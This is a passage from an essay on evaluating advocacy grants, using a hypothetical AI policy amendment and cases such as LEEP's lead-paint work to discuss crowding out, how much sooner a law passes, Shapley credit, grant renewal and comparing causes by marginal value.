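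Funders can gather evidence on whether their grants displace money from other donors. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes adjustments for the chance that its recommendations were crowding out other donors. It notes that other funders had paid for some of the bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but didn't fund. An AI policy funder could similarly check which of the proposals it rejected were funded elsewhere within a year.

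An evaluator can also count the full benefit and add up everyone's costs, rather than divide the benefit among the groups. GiveWell, for example, counted the time that teachers spent handing out deworming tablets at half its value, because it thought the teachers would otherwise have used the time less productively. This method avoids the question of how much credit each group deserves, but the evaluator still has to estimate what each partner's resources would have done elsewhere.

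Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has considered a model in which like-minded funders form a single community. If one member's grant displaces another's, the displaced money moves to the next-best project on a list they all accept. The grant's real effect is then the value of that next project, and it doesn't matter which member gets the credit. The model depends on the funders agreeing about what is worth funding. A few AI safety funders may agree, but a safety funder can't assume that money its grant frees up at a foundation with different aims will go to anything the safety funder values.

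### When advocacy only brings a law forward

The discussion so far has assumed that a law either passes or fails. Many campaigns speed up a law that would have passed eventually, so their effect is the amount of time gained. Some courts similarly hold that a cause must make its effect happen sooner. Under that rule, a fire that destroys a house just before a second fire would have is still the cause. A funder also has to ask how much sooner the campaign made the law pass.

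Suppose Group A raised an amendment's chance of passing this year from 60 to 70 percent. If the amendment would have had an even chance of passing in each later year after a defeat, the average delay would be two years. Group A's expected effect is then 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 years of the law, about ten weeks. If a defeated amendment would never have come up again, and the law will matter for 20 years, the expected effect is 0.1 × 20, or two years. The same 10-point increase in this year's chance of passage is worth ten times as much in the second case.

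LEEP, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, published an unusually open estimate of this kind (LEEP, 2021). It tested paint on sale in Malawi, found high levels of lead and took the results to the country's Bureau of Standards. The bureau already had limits on lead but had not enforced them, because it didn't know that local paint contained lead. The bureau confirmed that it was acting because of the study, and LEEP knew of nobody else working on the problem there. This is good evidence that LEEP caused the change.

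The evidence for how much sooner enforcement began was much weaker. LEEP assumed that enforcement would otherwise have begun eight years later, but called this figure "a guess." On that assumption, the programme would prevent the loss of one year of healthy life for $14. The cost would be $21 if enforcement came four years sooner, and $12 if it came twelve years sooner. Halving the time doesn't double the cost, partly because LEEP also counts the government's enforcement costs, at half their value, and only for the years LEEP brought forward. The cost depended more on paint's share of children's lead exposure, which was also uncertain. If that share were 5 percent instead of the assumed 20 percent, the cost would rise to $48.

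Funders can also estimate the value of faster policy change across many countries. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* calculated that introducing bans twice as fast could prevent 31 to 101 million children from being exposed over the next century. A funder would still need to estimate how much a particular campaign speeds up the bans.

Research on close votes gives some idea of how often a defeat only delays a policy. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local votes on paying for land conservation. Places where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such votes on average than places where one narrowly passed, which suggests that advocates try again in some places but not all.

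The economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed policies that narrowly passed or failed in American state referendums since 1900 (paper shared in Cowen 2023, *Persistence in policy*). A century later, just under 80 percent of those that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had failed. Effective altruist organisations have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years, but these results suggest that is far too short for a close referendum. A bill in a legislature may be different. There are hints that a win matters less where politicians can later pass a weaker version, as they often can with an amendment like Group A's.

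Evaluators can divide credit for making a law pass sooner in the same way as credit for making it more likely to pass. Suppose the law would have passed in ten years with neither group, in six with Group A alone and in seven with Group B alone, but passes now because both campaigned. Without Group A it would have passed seven years later, and without Group B six years later, so crediting each group with the full delay its absence would have caused gives 13 years of credit for a gain of ten. The Shapley shares are 5.5 years for Group A and 4.5 for Group B. The hardest figure to find is the ten years the law would have taken with neither group, and the groups are poorly placed to supply it. An evaluator could ask the trade association's lobbyist whether he expected the amendment to come back if the committee had rejected it, and how soon.

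## Which funding decisions can rest on contribution alone

By September the foundation knows that Group A wrote the amendment's central definition and that the group's draft helped a senator decide to act. It doesn't know whether the committee would have found another text without Group A's. An evaluator could need months to find out, and the answer wouldn't change some of the foundation's decisions. Other decisions depend on Group A's added effect, meaning how much more likely the amendment became because the group took part.

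| Decision | Is a contribution finding enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a grantee to account | Usually | The grantee controls its own work, but not what others would have done without it |
| Learning which tactics work | Often, if it covers several campaigns | The funder wants to know how a tactic worked and under what conditions |
| Renewing a grant | No | Someone else might do the work, and the money has other uses |
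| Choosing between causes | No | The funder has to compare what more money would achieve in each |

### Holding a grantee to account

A foundation that holds Group A to account wants to know whether the group did what it promised, did it well and described the results honestly. The contribution story covers most of this. It confirms that the group produced the report and gave the briefings, and it shows that the group's August letter went too far in claiming that its work had secured the result.

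Added effect would be an unfair standard here because it depends on things Group A didn't control. If Group C had written an equally good draft, Group A's added effect would have been almost nothing, however well Group A's staff had worked. A foundation that penalised Group A for this would also give it a reason to avoid capable allies, as happened with contribution analysis at Marie Stopes International.

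In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King described the Walton Family Foundation's system for advocacy grants. Each grantee states in advance who will accomplish what, by when, how much of it, and how anyone will know, and can change its targets later through a formal process. Their main case is TNTP, a nonprofit that promotes effective teaching. In 2009, with Walton's help, TNTP published a report urging schools to distinguish better between effective and ineffective teachers. Arne Duncan, the US education secretary, soon cited it in a speech. For a later report, TNTP and the foundation agreed to measure success by media coverage and downloads.

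Such measures suit accountability, since the grantee agrees to them beforehand and outsiders can verify them. Duncan's speech shows that the report reached a powerful official, but Holley and colleagues also call the speech "clear and objective evidence that TNTP was having an impact". Duncan may already have wanted to change how schools rated teachers, in which case the report gave him a good example for a policy he would have pursued anyway. Downloads are even weaker evidence. Steven Teles used them as an example of a vanity metric in *A shield not a sword*, an interview published by the consulting firm Firetail.

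A funder has a harder task when it must account for its own spending. Ton and colleagues explain that government donors often ask how large a programme's effect was because they need totals to report to parliament. Adding up their grantees' contributions would count a law more than once whenever several grantees contributed to it. The World Bank Group has added written accounts of results to its scorecard, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group says these are meant to use contribution analysis. Written accounts are unlikely to be added up in this way, but they don't give a parliament the total it wants.

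### Learning which tactics work

The contribution story is more useful than a measure of Group A's overall effect for learning which of its activities helped. In it, an aide asked for a narrower definition and received it the next day, which suggests that quick redrafting helped in at least one office. Even proof that the group had raised the amendment's chance of passing by 10 percentage points wouldn't show whether the report, the briefings or the April redraft had done it.

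One case can't show that a tactic works in general. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Mark Schmitt cite public interest lawsuits, which were a powerful innovation in the 1970s until their targets built their own organisations and learned to push back. Early victories can also backfire by alerting opponents or letting politicians feel they have dealt with a problem.

A foundation can learn more by comparing several campaigns, including failures, to see when the same step worked. If quick redrafting helped in four of five sympathetic offices and in none of five hostile ones, the foundation would have a usable lesson without estimating how much any campaign added. It would need that estimate only to decide whether one tactic achieves more than another for the same money.

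Funders are likely to learn the wrong lessons if they study only victories. Teles told Firetail that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success", because a group with a terrible strategy can get lucky. Schmitt complained that much evaluation only justifies what people already believe, and advised funders to investigate what they don't know. Group A's foundation, for example, might ask why two committee members were so wary of the trade association.

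### Four meanings of "important"

Once an evaluator has found several contributors, a funder will probably ask which of them mattered most. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, warned that contribution analysis can't answer this by itself, and still less measure the size of each factor's effect. He distinguished four reasonable ways to understand importance, and they rank the causes of Group A's amendment differently:

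- **Perceived influence** is how much the people involved think each factor mattered. Two committee members would name the newspaper story.
- **Causal role** is the part each factor played. Group A supplied the text, Group C secured the chair's support and the story overcame members' doubts. These roles have no obvious order.
- **Money spent** might put Group A first, with its $200,000, though a group can spend a lot and achieve little.
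- **Constraints overcome** are the obstacles each factor removed. If fear of the trade association was a bigger obstacle than the lack of a draft, the newspaper story comes out ahead of Group A.

Mayne doubted that the question has a numerical answer. Evaluators first have to decide which factors to compare and what they mean by importance, and a single figure would hide those choices. In a paper from the same year, Ton and colleagues, including Mayne, added that no one can estimate the size of one factor's contribution when the factors work only in combination. Evaluators could still calculate Shapley shares, but the result would depend on adopting a rule for splitting the joint effect.

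Perceived influence probably deserves the least weight. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), Mayne argued that stakeholders' opinions are not central to establishing a contribution and that outside causes play a limited role. The second point makes sense, because Group A's draft either helped the senator or didn't, whatever Group C was doing. But a contribution finding that leaves out Group C can't settle a renewal decision, because the foundation needs to know what Group C would do without Group A.

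When a foundation decides whether to renew Group A's grant, it needs to know the policy's chance of passing with the group and without it. It doesn't need to rank the causes of passage, which is what Mayne's doubts concern. Nobody can directly observe the difference between the two chances, but its meaning is clear even when people disagree about what "important" means.

### Renewing a grant

Suppose Group A asks for another $200,000 to get the protection extended to contractors in next year's session. Its record shows it can write text that legislators will use. The foundation also has to consider who would do the work otherwise and what else the money could achieve.

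The nine-condition framework in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, by consultants at Redstone Strategy Group, includes a way to estimate this. Users score each condition from 1 to 5 as it would be with the campaign and again as it would be without it. A formula converts each set of scores into a chance of success. The consultants call the difference between the two chances the campaign's "contribution", although it estimates attribution. They multiply this difference by the value of the policy and divide by the campaign's cost to get a return per dollar.

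The Western Energy Project, which campaigned to limit oil shale leasing on public land, calculated in this way that its involvement had raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two, which would be a very large effect. But such figures are based on scores that are opinions, and in this case the campaign used the framework itself. The consultants acknowledge that the estimates generally have large margins of error, and they suggest testing how sensitive the results are to conditions that might change.

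Group A's foundation could use a simpler version that varies only what the contribution story left open. Suppose the contractors' amendment has a 40 percent chance of passing if legislators have a workable text, and no chance otherwise. Group A would certainly supply a text, but someone else might if it didn't. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that another donor would pay for Group A's work if the foundation declined.

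| Chance that someone else supplies a text | Chance of passage without Group A | Group A's added effect | The grant's added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 75% | 30% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 36% | 4 points | 2 points |

The grant would add between 2 and 10 percentage points, at a cost of $20,000 to $100,000 a point. Whether that range is too wide to be useful depends on the foundation's alternatives. If its next-best grant of the same size would add 1 point to the chance of an equally valuable law, it should renew Group A's grant and stop investigating. If the next-best grant would add 12 points, it should decline. If the next-best grant would add 5 points, the decision depends on whether the chance of another text is above or below 75 percent. An evaluator could then spend the remaining time estimating that chance, perhaps by asking the committee's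 lawyer how long a draft would take her and whether Group C has hired someone to write one.

In March of last year's campaign, Group C had only a page of principles, which suggests that a substitute for Group A's draft was far from ready. But anyone can now copy the definition in the law, so the extension will be easier to write than the original. Group A's success has therefore made it easier to replace, and the bottom row of the table may be the most realistic. The foundation should vary its other assumptions too. If the amendment had only a 20 percent chance of passing with a workable text, both added effects would be half as large in every row.

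Ton and colleagues describe a more elaborate range in an evaluation of a programme supporting private companies in Ethiopia. The evaluators used case studies to check where the programme had improved the services available to firms. A survey then gave them low and high estimates of how much those services had helped, and they put both into a model of the national economy to estimate the number of jobs that resulted. They could compare supported firms with unsupported ones, whereas a foundation studying one amendment has to rely mostly on judgment for its upper and lower figures.

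### Judging advocates over many campaigns

Teles and Schmitt think it is almost impossible to evaluate individual advocacy projects. They advise funders to support many organisations and strategies, accept a considerable number of failures, and judge the return on the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. Evaluating over a long period also shows whether a policy lasts. For example, airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, while the American tax reform of 1986 was gradually undone.

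Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates instead of acts of advocacy. A funder would ask whether an organisation notices political changes early, adapts to them and attracts talented people, and whether others in its field listen to it. Programme officers would learn this by following the politics closely and reading what their grantees write, as staff at many conservative foundations did.

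Several evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in May 2011. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation can rarely show exactly who caused a change, but said it can help advocates and funders improve. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer pointed out that the article cited none of the tools evaluators had developed over the previous decade. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy said her organisation was already assessing sets of advocacy groups over five-year periods.

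Teles and Schmitt answered that one of these tools listed 43 activities and results from which users could build a "logic model", a diagram linking a group's work to its goals. They argued that anyone who picked from such a list was using judgment and should admit it. They also thought the tools paid too little attention to opponents.

The Redstone consultants raised a more difficult objection in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition when their environment is regular enough to predict and they have practised in it for a long time. Chess players meet both conditions. Advocacy is much less predictable, and its results may take years. If politics is as chaotic as Teles and Schmitt believe, programme officers will be slow to learn from experience whether to trust their own judgment or anyone else's.

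Reputation is a doubtful guide for other reasons. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that an organisation's competitors may judge it too harshly and its friends too generously. A reputation may also reflect access that won't last. Group C looks influential because it has long known the committee chair, and it could lose most of that influence if the chair retires.

Some groups will also look skilled because they were lucky. If 64 groups each fought five campaigns, with an even chance of winning each one whatever they did, two on average would win all five. Teles told Firetail that advocacy is like Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where chance mostly decides when the loaded chamber comes up but the advocate has to have put a bullet in it. He thinks nobody can evaluate this, but an evaluator can at least check whether a group was prepared. Group A had its draft ready when the newspaper story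 appeared, which is better evidence of its quality than the vote.

Judging a whole portfolio reduces the role of luck, but a small portfolio's result may depend on a single win. Suppose a foundation credits nine of its ten grants with 1 unit of benefit each and the tenth with 91. If the law behind those 91 units would have passed anyway, the portfolio produced only 9 units. The foundation therefore still has to estimate how much one campaign added, a task Teles and Schmitt hoped to avoid.

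Averaging also cannot correct an error that affects every grant, such as a habit of funding popular campaigns that would win without help. Teles and Schmitt want funders to look for above-average returns, which investors call "alpha". Investors measure this against a market index, but advocacy funders have no equivalent. A foundation could still follow much of their advice by judging most grantees on the quality of their organisations and investigating only its largest wins in detail.

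### Choosing between causes

Knowing that its grantees contributed to laws on both AI policy and housing doesn't much help a foundation decide how to divide its money between the two fields. It also needs to know how much difference the grantees made and how much good the laws do. Even then, it would know only what past money achieved on average, whereas the next grant should depend on marginal value, meaning the good that an additional dollar would do.

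The average benefit of a funder's past grants to a cause can differ greatly from the benefit of its next grant. Suppose a funder has spent $10 million each on AI policy and housing, and its AI grants have produced 100 units of benefit while its housing grants have produced 50. AI policy has the higher average, at 10 units per million dollars against 5. But the first $2 million of AI grants produced 80 of those units, and the most recent million produced only 1, while housing has steadily produced 5 per million. Unless something has changed, the next million should go to housing.

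Coefficient Giving has historically tried to reason this way. In his March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger says that an extra dollar should do roughly the same good in any of its funds, and that the organisation should move money whenever this isn't true. He also likes the approach because it lets a funder support any proposal that clears its bar without imposing its own strategy on grantees. He gives no figures for the marginal return in each fund, so outsiders can't tell how close the organisation comes to its ideal.

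Berger also describes a weakness. Many of the organisation's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far better than the least valuable grants it was still willing to make. Staff often had to recruit a founder or in effect create an organisation before there was anything to fund, so a funder that only compared the proposals it received would have missed these opportunities. With larger budgets in 2026, Berger wants to shift attention from marginal trade-offs to more ambitious goals, although he says the trade-offs remain.

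Past successes are therefore easy to misread. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the MATS training programme, in 2019, was for $250,000. MATS was then a student side project, and an extra dollar probably did far more for it than it would now, so the grant's success is weak evidence for expanding the programme further. It is better evidence for looking for other promising side projects, but a funder would also have to count the small early grants that came to nothing to judge what that search is worth.

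Grantmakers' time may be a better basis for comparing causes than money. Berger writes that supporting existing grantees and creating new organisations compete for grantmakers' scarce time, and that new organisations take far more work per dollar at first. A funder short of staff time should ask what another month of a grantmaker's time would achieve in each cause. It can estimate this from past grants only if it recorded how much staff time each one took.
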